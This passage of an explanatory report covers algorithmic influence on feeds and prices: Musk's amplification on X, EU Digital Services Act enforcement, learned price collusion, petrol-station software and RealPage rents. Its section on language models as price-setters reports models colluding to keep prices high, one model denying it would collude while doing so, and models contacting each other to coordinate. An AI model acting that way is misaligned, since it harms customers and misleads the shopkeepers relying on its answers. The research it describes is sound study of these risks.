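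Efstratiou and colleagues found that Musk's posts appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of their 376 users and the algorithmic feeds of 179. Researchers originally collected these feeds for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), which also found that the algorithm amplified Musk far more than anyone else. Both results use data gathered between 11 and 27 February, which include the days of the unusual boost and may exaggerate his normal advantage.

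Musk's attention may have helped other accounts too. Those he had replied to or reposted reached about four more people per 1,000 users in the algorithmic feed than similar accounts he had ignored. He interacted with 99 right-leaning accounts, about twice as many as expected if he had chosen accounts without regard to politics. Once the researchers allowed for his attention, verification and style of posting, right-leaning accounts no longer had an advantage over neutral ones. An owner could therefore tilt a feed politically without a rule that mentions politics. But Musk may have replied to accounts whose posts were already spreading, which would produce the same pattern.

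The evidence for the 2024 presidential election is weaker. Graham and Andrejevic collected engagement figures for Musk and several prominent political accounts from 1 January to 25 October. They used a statistical test for sudden shifts and found one around 13 July, the day Musk endorsed Donald Trump. They compared how much engagement rose after that date. The last row of the table is a rough calculation from their figures.

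| Change after 13 July 2024 | Musk | Other political accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% |
| Likes per view | about +20% | about +46% |

Views per post rose by about 6.4 million more for Musk than for other accounts, according to *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024). His likes per view rose more slowly than theirs, which would be expected if X had started showing his posts to people with little interest in them. But views from curious readers who disagreed with his endorsement would have had the same effect.

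The main problem is the date, because a gunman tried to assassinate Trump on 13 July and Musk endorsed him shortly afterwards. Comparing Musk's account with others controls for a general rise in political interest, but not for extra interest in Musk, who had just become part of the campaign. The study was also a preprint, covered few accounts and relied on data that X had made harder to collect. In its comparison of five Republican and five Democratic accounts, Republican posts gained about 950,000 extra views after the endorsement, but retweets did not differ significantly between the parties. Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who was not involved, told Iyer that it was hard to know whether the pattern was intentional or "a quirk of a warped algorithm".

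If X did boost its owner in 2024, the power went to Musk, and the algorithm did not start making new kinds of decisions. After the election, Trump named him to lead the Department of Government Efficiency, an initiative to shrink the federal government, and he joined calls with foreign leaders. This is the clearest example so far of someone who controlled a feed gaining influence over a government. But Musk had also spent more than $200 million on the election and appeared at Trump's rallies, and he had about 203 million followers, according to Fortune (2024). His money and fame could have won him the same role without help from the ranking.

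Musk's position also depended on Trump. The two men fell out publicly in 2025 over Trump's tax and spending bill, which Musk could not stop despite controlling X's feed. They had apparently made peace by September 2026, when the US Justice Department took X's side in a legal dispute with the European Union.

### What the EU has done about ranking

The dispute concerns the Digital Services Act, an EU law that applies its strictest rules to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to elections and public debate. The law lists the design of recommendation systems as a factor in those risks. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It usually issues a preliminary finding first, which the company can contest before a final decision.

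| Date | Platform | Step | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | TikTok | Proceedings opened | Election risks, including recommendations |
| December 2025 | X | Fine of €120 million | Paid checkmarks, advertising records and researchers' access to data |
| July 2026 | Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary finding | Addictive design, including personalised recommendations |
| November 2026 | TikTok | Preliminary finding | Recommendations that draw users into harmful content |
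| November 2026 | Facebook and Instagram | Binding commitments | Reporting illegal content and appealing against moderation |
| December 2026 | Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary finding | Scam advertisements |

By early December 2026 the Commission had issued 20 preliminary findings under the law and fined three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. Two of the three, Temu and AliExpress, are online shops. None of the fines was for how a platform ranked political posts.

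The Commission has come closest to regulating ranking directly in its November finding on TikTok. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that the Commission wants the company to redesign the "For You" feed because it can keep showing vulnerable people videos about depression or body image. TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate". This case is about mental health and is separate from the investigation into Romania's election. The Commission is still examining how visible Facebook and Instagram make political content, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*.

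The law has changed some of what platforms do. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct the problems behind its fine (Satellifacts, *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X*, 2026). X nevertheless asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision to fine it, and the US Justice Department applied to support X. The department had intervened for another of Musk's companies two months earlier (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). The Commission said it was ready to defend the fine in court.

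The law also requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling users. Evidence from X suggests this may do little for people who have already used an algorithmic feed, because they keep following the accounts they found there. Parties and publishers would also still have a reason to write for the algorithm as long as most of their readers use the algorithmic feed.

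Access to data could make more difference to what outsiders can find out. The law lets researchers vetted by regulators request non-public data, and *A Code-Level Audit of X* lists what they would need. For instance, X's newer code can have Grok label a post as left, right or neutral. The released code doesn't use this label to rank posts, but a setting that is off by default would record how many posts of each kind X shows to each user. Researchers would need X's actual settings and internal records to find out whether X collects those counts and what it does with them.

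## How do pricing algorithms come to charge more than competition would allow?

Airlines and hotels have used pricing algorithms for decades, and many online shops and petrol stations now do too. Customers feel the effect directly in what they pay, but only if the software makes prices higher or lower than they would otherwise be. It could do so in four ways:

- Learned tacit collusion. Programs find out by trial and error that it pays to keep prices high, although the sellers have agreed to nothing.
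- Faster reaction. A seller that answers its rivals' price changes within minutes gives them less reason to cut prices.
- A shared supplier. Competing sellers use the same software company, which pools their data or recommends similar prices to all of them.
- Better demand prediction. A program forecasts what customers will pay, which can raise or lower prices while competition stays as strong as before.

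### Competitive and monopoly prices

Economists have studied several of these ideas in the same simulated market. Two sellers offer similar products that cost £1 each to make (the simulation has no currency, so pounds are used for convenience). Most customers buy the cheaper product, but some prefer the other one, and some buy nothing if both are expensive.

The competitive price is the one at which neither seller could earn more by changing its own price alone. In this market it is about £1.47. A single company that owned both products would charge about £1.93, the monopoly price. The table gives each seller's profit per 100 potential customers.

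| Prices | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge £1.47 | £22.29 | £22.29 |
| Both charge £1.93 | £33.75 | £33.75 |
| A cuts to £1.66, B stays at £1.93 | about £41 | about £20 |

If both sellers are charging £1.93, A can gain about £7 by undercutting B for one period. But if B responds and both prices drop to the competitive level, A earns over £11 less than before in every period that the low prices last. A seller that expects this response may leave its price high without speaking to its rival. This is tacit collusion. Many economists use the term only when the threat of such a response keeps prices up, which excludes sellers who charge too much by mistake.

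### How a program can learn to collude

Q-learning is a simple way for a program to learn from rewards. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it might face and a column for each price it might charge. In the simulations in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), a situation is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the previous period. Each seller can choose from 15 prices, so the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells.

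Each cell holds an estimate of the profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation and choosing well afterwards. After each period, the program updates the one cell it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate, α, sets how much weight the program gives to new experience. The discount factor, δ, sets how much future profit counts compared with profit today. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and a cell's estimate is £600. The program charges that cell's price, earns £34 and reaches a situation in which the best estimate is £620. These figures give a value of 34 + 0.95 × 620, or £623. The program then updates the cell's estimate to 0.85 × 600 + 0.15 × 623, or about £603.

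A program that always chose the price with the highest estimate might never try a better one. Calvano and colleagues therefore made their programs choose prices at random at first, then less and less often. In the main set-up, the chance of a random price falls from 67% after 100,000 periods to about 2% after a million.

The researchers ran this set-up 1,000 times, usually until neither program had changed its strategy for 100,000 periods. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they had no way to communicate except through their prices. To measure how far profits rose, the researchers used an index:

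profit index = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 if the sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 if they earn as much as a monopolist would. It averaged 0.849. In the market above, this means a profit of about £32.02 for each seller, because (32.02 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29) = 0.849. With other learning rates and amounts of experimentation, the index ranged from about 0.7 to 0.9.

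### What happens when one seller undercuts

High profits could mean that the programs had learned to punish undercutting, or that they had learned badly. To find out which, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled, forced one program to cut its price for one period, then let it choose freely again.

In many runs, both sellers had settled on a price of £1.78. After one of them undercut, the other lowered its price by about 13% in the next period, to roughly £1.54, whether the first cut had been large or small. The program that had undercut also charged a low price in that period. Prices then rose gradually, and the punishment usually ended after five to seven periods. Despite the brief gain in customers, undercutting reduced the program's total discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

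After a small price cut, both programs often charged even less than the reduced price before prices recovered. This makes sense as punishment for the cut, but a simple drift back to the usual prices would not explain it.

Two other tests support the view that the threat of punishment keeps prices high. A program with no memory of past prices can't punish a rival, and punishment has little effect on a program that gives little weight to future profits. Prices should therefore fall in both cases, and they did. When the researchers reduced the weight on future profits by lowering the discount factor to 0.35, the index dropped to 0.16. Even that overstates the remaining collusion, because the competitive price was not among the 15 available prices, and rounding it up to the next available one would by itself give an index of about 0.12.

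Collusion weakened with more sellers but did not disappear. The index was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. It also fell below 0.6 when one seller kept entering and leaving the market at random.

### Objections to the simulations

Q-learning is slow because it updates only one cell at a time. With mid-range settings, the programs needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle. If they changed prices every five minutes, that would take eight years, and a real market is unlikely to stay the same for that long.

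Profits began to rise well before the programs settled, and a company could train its program in a simulation before using it to set real prices. But what a program learns with one rival helps little with another. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2. The programs then learned to collude again in less than a tenth of the original 850,000 periods, though that could still mean tens of thousands of price changes.

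Other researchers doubt that the programs are colluding. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), some studies attribute apparently collusive prices to too little experimentation, and others to the structure of the learning rule. Asker and colleagues found that prices depend heavily on whether a program works out what it would have earned at prices it didn't charge. Such a program can learn that undercutting would have been profitable without trying it.

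In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply to an earlier version of that work. They argue that the programs in it explored mechanically, whereas programs that explore at random learn genuine collusion. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) is consistent with both views. It reports that limited experimentation can lock Q-learning programs into high prices, which may or may not be the prices that rational sellers would keep. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) makes the opposite claim about another class of programs.

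Customers pay too much whether the programs are colluding or have merely learned badly, but the difference affects how long the high prices would last. A seller would have a reason to replace a program that was missing an easy profit by not undercutting rivals. If rivals would retaliate against a lower price with cuts of their own, the seller would gain nothing by switching to a program that undercuts them.

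The learning method also affects how high prices go. In *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023), programs that used neural networks instead of a table competed in the same market and charged £1.65 on average, which is 38% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Measuring collusion by profit instead of price can give quite a different result for the same market. If both sellers always charged £1.65, the profit index would be 0.57, because the first few pence above the competitive price add much more profit than the last few.

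### Language models as price-setters

A language model already has a great deal of knowledge from its training, so it may not need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn a market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested this by having OpenAI's GPT-4 set each seller's prices in Calvano's market for 300 periods.

In each period, the model received recent prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous period. It then wrote new notes and set a price. It was not told how demand depended on price or that its competitor was also a program.

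The researchers compared two sets of instructions that both told the model to maximise long-run profit. One then repeated this goal, while the other mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both. The instructions that repeated the goal raised profits close to the monopoly level, while those that mentioned undercutting produced an index of about 0.55.

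Fish and colleagues later ran more tests, including one in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model. The index values below are calculated from the average profits they report for the last 50 periods.

| Model and instructions | Average price | Average profit | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, mentions undercutting | £1.69 | £28.62 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, mentions undercutting and prefers earlier profit | £1.69 | £28.25 | 0.52 |
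| GPT-5.2, repeats the profit goal | £1.79 | £27.19 | 0.43 |

Telling GPT-4 to prefer earlier profit made almost no difference, although a rational seller who cares less about the future should be more tempted to undercut. GPT-5.2 still charged well above the competitive price, but earned less than GPT-4 did with the same instructions. Two sellers who both charged £1.79 in every period would have earned about £32 each, so the GPT-5.2 sellers' prices must often have differed from each other or changed between periods or runs.

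The models' notes sometimes mentioned a wish to avoid price wars, which might explain why they kept prices high, but a model's stated reasons may have little to do with what it does. To test this, Fish and colleagues returned to early points in the GPT-4 runs, replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it set prices again. Over 3,024 trials, its prices rose by about 4p on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. The notes clearly affected prices, but the changes were small compared with the 45p gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

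The models also responded to each other's prices, though less strongly than the Q-learning programs did. With the instructions that repeated the profit goal, when one seller's price was 10p lower, the other's was about 1p lower in the next period, which is a mild punishment. Some of the high prices may come from a general reluctance to undercut, which would make them collusive in a looser sense than Calvano's.

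These results address the objection about speed, but not the one about set-up. Changing a few words in the instructions changed profits substantially, and so did changing the model. Lee put four sellers in a version of the same market and gave them the cheapest models from four companies, with as little reasoning as each company's settings allowed. The profit index was 0.79 when all four sellers used Anthropic's Claude, 0.72 with Google's Gemini and 0.24 with DeepSeek. Sellers using OpenAI's GPT made no more than the competitive profit, but customers did not benefit, because GPT's prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove buyers away.

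Real competitors are likely to use different software, which might make it harder for them to coordinate. Lee found that mixing models did not reliably lower the index. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than expected from the single-model markets, because Gemini opened with the highest price and the others could follow. Only the market with one seller of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Two sellers using GPT were enough to stop prices from settling. Some combinations seem to break collusion, such as the pairing mentioned earlier of a language model with a simpler learning program.

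A seller who tells the model not to collude may not prevent collusion. Lee reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) found in a different simulated market that a written prohibition did not reduce collusion, whereas outside enforcement did. Asking the model whether it will collude may not help either. Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a shopkeeper into collusion, and it said no. A shopkeeper who relied on that answer in good faith could still end up charging collusive prices.

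All these experiments leave out much of what happens in real markets, such as new products, changing costs and customers who compare prices in different ways. They also don't let the algorithms communicate with each other. Fish and colleagues cite a test by the company Andon Labs in which language models could contact each other and did so to collude, so the pricing experiments may understate the problem in some settings.

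### How a faster seller raises prices

Prices can also rise when no program punishes anyone. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) studies markets where one seller can change its prices more often than a rival and uses a program that responds to the rival's price.

Suppose a slow shop sets its price once a week and a fast shop can change its price every hour. If the slow shop cuts its price, the fast one cuts its own almost at once, and the slow shop gains few customers. If the slow shop raises its price, the fast one raises its own a little too, so the slow shop loses fewer customers. The slow shop therefore does best by choosing a higher price. The fast shop then charges slightly less and takes most of the sales.

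In Calvano's market, the effect can be calculated exactly. The slow shop knows that the fast one will respond with its most profitable price, and sets its own price accordingly.

| | Slow shop's price | Fast shop's price | Slow shop's profit | Fast shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices at the same time | £1.47 | £1.47 | £22 | £22 |
| Fast shop responds to slow shop | £1.64 | £1.54 | £24 | £29 |

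Both shops earn more and customers pay more, although each shop is only maximising its own immediate profit. The profit index is about 0.37, and someone looking only at profits might easily mistake this for moderate collusion. MacKay and Brown made the same point to the UK's competition authority, which had focused on the risk of algorithms helping sellers collude.

The slow shop earns more than before but less than its faster rival. If it buys equally fast software, it may lose the higher prices that come from the difference in speed. Lee found a similar division of profits among the language models. Gemini led prices upwards but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged a few pence less.

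Brown and MacKay (2021) collected hourly prices from five large online retailers and found that each changed its prices at regular intervals, some much more often than others. The faster retailers appeared to use automatic rules that responded to the slower ones' prices. These findings support the model's assumptions, but they can't show what prices would have been if all five retailers had changed them equally often.

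A fast seller might set prices to push its rival's price up, rather than just respond in its own immediate interest. In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025), the faster seller does this by committing to a rule for several periods. For example, its program might match a price of £1.93 but drop to £1, the cost of the product, if the rival charges anything less. In Calvano's market, the rival would earn about £34 by going along and about £7 by resisting. It doesn't need to care about the future, because the faster seller responds before the rival has sold much at the lower price.

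This is closer to a threat than to ordinary competition, but only one seller makes it. Competition law generally looks for an agreement, and *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) points out that a firm with a better algorithm can start this kind of harm alone. The threat must be believable, however. If a seller lost money every time it carried out the rule, it would be tempted to change it, and a rival that understood this might hold out.

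### Sellers who share a supplier

Two hotels that would never discuss their prices might both buy software from the same company. If the company sees both hotels' bookings and recommends the prices that maximize their combined profit, the hotels could reach the monopoly price without learning anything about each other. Much of the concern about rent-setting software is about this kind of arrangement.

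Prices can rise even if the supplier keeps each client's data separate. Suppose two shops each estimate what a customer will pay, and each is equally likely to charge £8 or £12. The customer buys from the cheaper one. If the estimates are independent, both shops charge £12 only a quarter of the time, so the customer pays £9 on average. If both shops use the same program and always get the same estimate, the customer pays £10 on average. Neither shop has raised its average price, but the customer can no longer avoid one shop's £12 price by buying from the other at £8.

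*Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) analyses this problem in markets where sellers set a separate price for each customer. The more closely the sellers' algorithms agree, the worse off customers are. When customers are very sensitive to price, sellers may even have reason to choose a less accurate algorithm because it agrees with their rival's.

The best evidence outside simulations concerns buyers. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, cite research by Decarolis and Rovigatti on advertisers who bid for online space through intermediaries. When competing advertisers used the same intermediary, they paid less and the platform selling the space lost money. But the intermediaries were also becoming more concentrated, so the result is not due only to software.

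Language models could make shared suppliers more common, since thousands of shops might use the same model with similar instructions. But a shared model does not guarantee high prices. In Lee's experiment, four sellers using DeepSeek gained far less than four using Claude.

### When better forecasts change prices

A program that predicts demand well can raise prices without weakening competition. An ice-cream seller who knows that tomorrow will be hot can charge more tomorrow and less on the next cold day. This hurts customers who buy on hot days and helps those who buy on cold days, and the average price could rise or fall.

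Better demand forecasts could make collusion possible in some markets and harder in others, according to work by Miklós-Thal and Tucker that Assad and colleagues describe. Forecasts can make collusion harder by showing a seller when demand will be unusually high. The seller has more to gain from undercutting its rivals then, and they will punish it later, when there are fewer customers to lose.

This makes real price data difficult to interpret. If prices rise after a shop installs new software, the software may have reduced competition, or it may just have detected that customers would pay more. One way to tell these apart is to look at shops with no competitors, because better forecasts should help them too, but the software can't reduce competition there.

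### German petrol stations

Since 2013, Germany's petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time, so that drivers can find cheap fuel. Stations can also use the data to watch each other's prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these records in the first published study of how pricing algorithms affect competition in a real market.

The records cover every station from 2016 to 2018 but don't show which ones used pricing software, so the researchers inferred this from three features of each station's behaviour: how many times a day it changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. For each feature, they looked for the week in which it changed most sharply. If at least two of these breaks came within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 30% of stations met this test,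 and most of the breaks came in mid-2017, around when the software became widely available.

Comparing adopters with other stations would still be misleading if, for example, better managers were more likely to buy the software. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions by the headquarters of brands such as Aral and Shell. A brand that adopts a program can train its stations to use it and help pay for it, whatever the local manager is like. Headquarters decisions aren't public either, so the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that seemed to have adopted the software. As a check, they repeated the analysis with the quality of local broadband, which the software needs, and found similar but somewhat larger effects.

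The table gives results from the 2021 working paper. A station's margin is the difference between its retail price and the wholesale price.

| Stations | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| All adopters | +0.8 cents a litre (about 9%) |
| Adopters with no competitor in their postcode | No significant change |
| Adopters with a competitor in their postcode | +0.9 cents a litre |
| Two-station markets where one adopted | No change |
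| Two-station markets where both adopted | +3.2 cents a litre (about 38%) |

In markets with two fuel stations, prices rose by 4 cents a litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank, where both stations adopted pricing algorithms. Assad and colleagues report the same pattern in the published version of the paper and add that in markets with three stations, margins rose only if all three adopted.

Better forecasts don't explain this pattern well, because stations without local competitors should have benefited from them too. Those stations' average prices hardly changed, and their highest prices fell. The result also doesn't match Brown and MacKay's account of a single fast seller, which predicts higher prices when only one station adopts. But petrol may be a poor test of that account, because stations could already see each other's prices and change their own several times a day.

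Learned collusion fits the evidence better. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, as they might if the programs needed time to learn. Stations in these markets also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut immediately with their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The more expensive station became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. This would make sense if the programs had learned that undercutting is unprofitable. But the year's delay could also mean that managers took time to trust the software, or that the supplier adjusted it.

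The researchers' method of identifying adopters raises more basic doubts. A station that changed its behaviour because of a new owner or company policy might be counted as an adopter, while one that installed the software without changing much would be counted as a non-adopter. Random errors of this kind would probably make the effect look smaller than it is. A worse problem is that one of the three signs of adoption, a quicker response to rivals, is itself a change in how stations compete. If two stations began to watch each other more closely for some other reason, the researchers could have classified both as adopters and attributed their higher margins to the software.

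The headquarters comparison controls for differences between local managers, but a brand could have introduced new software and a new pricing strategy at the same time. The data also don't show which program each station used. Two neighbouring stations' prices could look much the same whether the stations used separate programs that learned to collude or the same supplier's program. The software companies' customer lists would show which stations bought which program and when.

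## How far do algorithmic prices reach beyond the market they are set in?

Tenants can't switch landlords as easily as German drivers can switch petrol stations, because moving is expensive and rent takes a large share of their income. If software raises rents in the buildings that use it, other landlords' tenants could end up paying more too, and the increases could then affect household budgets, inflation and politics.

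RealPage is the largest US supplier of rent-setting software. President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers estimated in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) that landlords use RealPage's software for nearly one in four apartments in buildings with five or more apartments.

### How the software recommends a rent

The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), a court filing in its case against RealPage, describes how the company's newest product works. One model predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment in a given building. Two others predict how likely current tenants are to renew. The software compares these forecasts with the number of leases the landlord needs to sign. If the predicted applicants outnumber the apartments, it recommends a higher rent.

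RealPage built the models with confidential data from competing landlords, including applications, signed leases and renewal offers, and also used competitors' data to recommend rents for individual buildings. RealPage says landlords may follow, change or ignore the recommendations. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) cites a press report that managers accept them 80% to 90% of the time. This acceptance rate doesn't show that the rents are too high, since managers would also accept good advice.

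It matters more whether RealPage's software maximises each landlord's own profit or the combined profit of all its clients, because maximising combined profit would mean higher rents. Outside researchers can't see which it does.

### The federal case and the settlement

In August 2024 the Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, and in January 2025 they added six landlords. They alleged that the landlords had illegally shared confidential data through RealPage's pricing software and used it to align their rents. They also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software, arguing that rivals couldn't compete without making similar data deals with landlords.

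Some of the allegations concerned limits built into the software, which would not recommend a rent below a floor based on competitors' data but could go above the corresponding ceiling. With a floor of $1,500 and a ceiling of $2,000, for example, it would recommend $1,500 even if weak demand pointed to $1,450, but it could recommend $2,050 if strong demand pointed to that rent.

RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing, as Fortune (2025) reported. A federal judge approved the deal in May 2026, according to Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. It has five main terms:

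- The software may not use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent, apart from narrow exceptions. A new building without enough records, for example, may borrow data from a building in a different metropolitan area.
- RealPage may train its models on confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
- The existing models may distinguish between states but not between cities. Future models trained on confidential data may not distinguish between parts of the country at all.
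- Recommended rents must be able to fall below the floor by the same percentage as they can rise above the ceiling, and each landlord chooses that percentage.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years. The terms last for seven years, though the department can end them after four.

Competing landlords can still use the same software, trained partly on each other's old data, so their rents may continue to move together.

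The settlement ended only the federal government's case against RealPage. North Carolina was still pursuing its own in May, WSOC-TV reported. In July the Department of Justice filed a proposed settlement with Willow Bridge, one of the landlords. In October a judge in Tennessee gave final approval to a deal in which 41 landlords will pay renters $359.9 million. These landlords also deny wrongdoing, and the renters' claims against RealPage continue, according to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025*.

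### Two estimates of the effect on rents

Calder-Wang and Kim studied 37,216 apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas between 2005 and 2019. They drew on conference surveys, press releases and social media pages to identify which management companies used pricing software. This is more direct than the method in the German petrol study, which inferred adoption from price movements.

In the recession of 2009, buildings that used pricing software charged nearly 4% less rent than similar buildings that didn't. During the recovery, in 2015 and 2016, they charged almost 3% more and had more empty apartments. Quicker reactions to the market would explain the lower rents in the recession. The higher rents in the recovery could come from quicker reactions, weaker competition or both.

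Calder-Wang and Kim looked for signs of weaker competition in two ways, first by comparing neighbourhoods. Where more buildings used the same pricing program, its users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. If the software only helped landlords react to demand, its users' rents and occupancy should have risen or fallen together as more landlords adopted it. But rising costs in the same neighbourhoods could also have led to higher rents and more empty apartments.

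They then modelled how tenants in ten cities chose between apartments, and tested whether the rents were better explained by each owner maximising its own profit or by all users of a program maximising their joint profit. From 2009 to 2017, joint profit explained the rents better for each of the two main programs, RealPage's YieldStar and a competitor called LRO. They found no clear sign of coordination between users of different programs.

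The gap between the two assumptions came to $24.90 a month per apartment in 2019. The council's estimate for 2023 is $70. The table converts both into a yearly cost for a household that spends 30% of its income on rent.

| | Calder-Wang and Kim | Council of Economic Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Extra rent per month | $24.90 | $70 |
| Share of rent | 1.4% | 4% |
| Extra rent per year | $299 | $840 |
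| Share of household income | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| National total per year | about $1.3 billion | $3.8 billion |

For a household that spends half its income on rent, the shares of income would be 0.7% and 2%. The first national total is the monthly figure multiplied by 4.2 million apartments and 12 months. Calder-Wang and Kim give $1.5 billion, which doesn't match their figure of $105 million a month.

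The two estimates are not independent, because the council relied on an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's research. It used that version to support its assumption that landlords who used the same program were coordinating, and as the source of its figures for how readily tenants move. In that version, a building that raised its rent by 1% lost about 4.8% of its tenants, but if all the buildings did so together, they lost only about 1.9%. CEA (2024) explains in an appendix that it placed software users between these figures, according to their market share.

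Suppose the landlords of a fifth of a city's apartments use the same pricing program. If they all raise rents by 1%, they lose about 4.2% of their tenants. In the standard model, the most profitable markup over the cost of letting an apartment equals the rent divided by the percentage of tenants lost when rent rises by 1%. If that cost is $1,400 a month, a landlord acting alone charges $1,769 and the group charges $1,835. The $66 difference depends heavily on how tenants are assumed to respond, which is much harder to observe than rents.

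The renters' lawyers estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, depending on the local market. These figures are used in dividing the settlement money, but no court has ruled on whether they are right. About $222 million remains after lawyers' fees and other approved deductions, but before administrative costs. That would be $53 for each of 4.2 million apartments, which is less than one year's extra rent on either estimate in the table. Individual payments could be higher because many tenants won't claim.

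### Does a higher rent mean collusion?

RealPage denies that its software makes housing less affordable. Its chief executive, Dirk Wakeham, called the company "part of the solution to addressing the cost of housing" in a statement carried by National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. He said the software helped landlords make independent decisions. The lower rents in the recession give this defence some support and suggest that banning the software outright would also remove a benefit.

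Pooled data could change rents even if every landlord maximised only its own profit, because landlords would know more about demand. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) sets out to separate this effect from collusion. Calder-Wang and Kim say they can't tell from their results how coordinated rents come about. Such rents could arise by mistake, for example if a program underestimated how many tenants would leave after an increase and so recommended too high a rent.

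A different argument, presented by PYMNTS and based on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, is that the measured effect is so small because apartment buildings are usually more than 90% full. When one landlord raises the rent, nearby buildings have little room for tenants who want to leave, so there is little competition for coordination to remove. If this is right, the same software could raise prices more in a market where sellers have plenty of spare capacity.

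### From users to everyone else

Tenants whose landlords have never bought the software may also pay more. If the buildings that use it become more expensive, some of their tenants look elsewhere, and other landlords can charge more because demand has risen. Both estimates leave this out, so both sets of researchers expect the true cost to be higher.

Even a small effect on rents charged by landlords who don't use RealPage's software could matter as much as the direct effect. The United States has about 46 million occupied rental homes, of which roughly 42 million are priced without the software. If rents on those homes rose by $2 a month, tenants would pay about $1 billion more a year.

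None of these studies measured that increase, however. The closest evidence is Calder-Wang and Kim's comparison of neighbourhoods, in which LRO users did not charge significantly more where YieldStar was common, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. In the German petrol study, margins did not rise in two-station markets when only one station adopted the software, so one firm's higher prices may not always spread to its rivals.

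The effect of rent-pricing software on inflation must be small. RealPage's clients let about a tenth of US rental homes. If the software raises their rents by 1.4% to 4%, average rents rise by 0.14% to 0.4%. Housing makes up about a third of the consumer price index, most of it estimated from rents. Even if all of that third rose as much as average rents, the index would be only 0.05% to 0.13% higher. This would be a single increase spread over the years in which landlords adopted the software, so it can't explain much of the recent rise in the cost of living.

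### Amazon's Project Nessie

An online shop can affect its rivals' prices more directly, because many of them use software that copies its prices. In September 2023, 17 states and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, sued Amazon. Part of their complaint alleged that Amazon had used an algorithm called Project Nessie to raise prices across online retail.

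According to the complaint, Nessie predicted which of Amazon's price increases other shops would follow. Suppose Amazon sells a kettle for $20, and a rival that may not know about Nessie uses software to match Amazon's price. If Nessie raises the price to $22 and the rival follows, Amazon keeps the higher price, and the rival's customers also pay $2 more.

The FTC alleged that Amazon's Nessie algorithm earned the company more than $1 billion. It said that in April 2018 alone, Nessie set the prices of more than 8 million items, for which customers paid nearly $194 million. A billion dollars is about $8 for each US household over the life of the program. That doesn't include any extra that customers of other shops paid, which matters most for spillover and is the hardest to estimate.

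Amazon replied that the FTC had grossly mischaracterised Nessie. Amazon said the tool was meant to stop price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, and that it had scrapped Nessie years earlier because it didn't work as intended. The FTC says Amazon switched Nessie on and off several times and paused it in 2019, but that a senior executive later suggested reviving it.

Both sides could be describing the same program, since one that prevents very low prices also raises prices for customers. Its legality depends on whether Amazon was escaping a price war that made no business sense or ending normal competition. In 2024 Judge John Chun refused to dismiss the FTC's claims. As of late 2025 the trial was scheduled for February 2027, so the sums and the account of how rivals responded are still allegations.

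### Do online prices change inflation?

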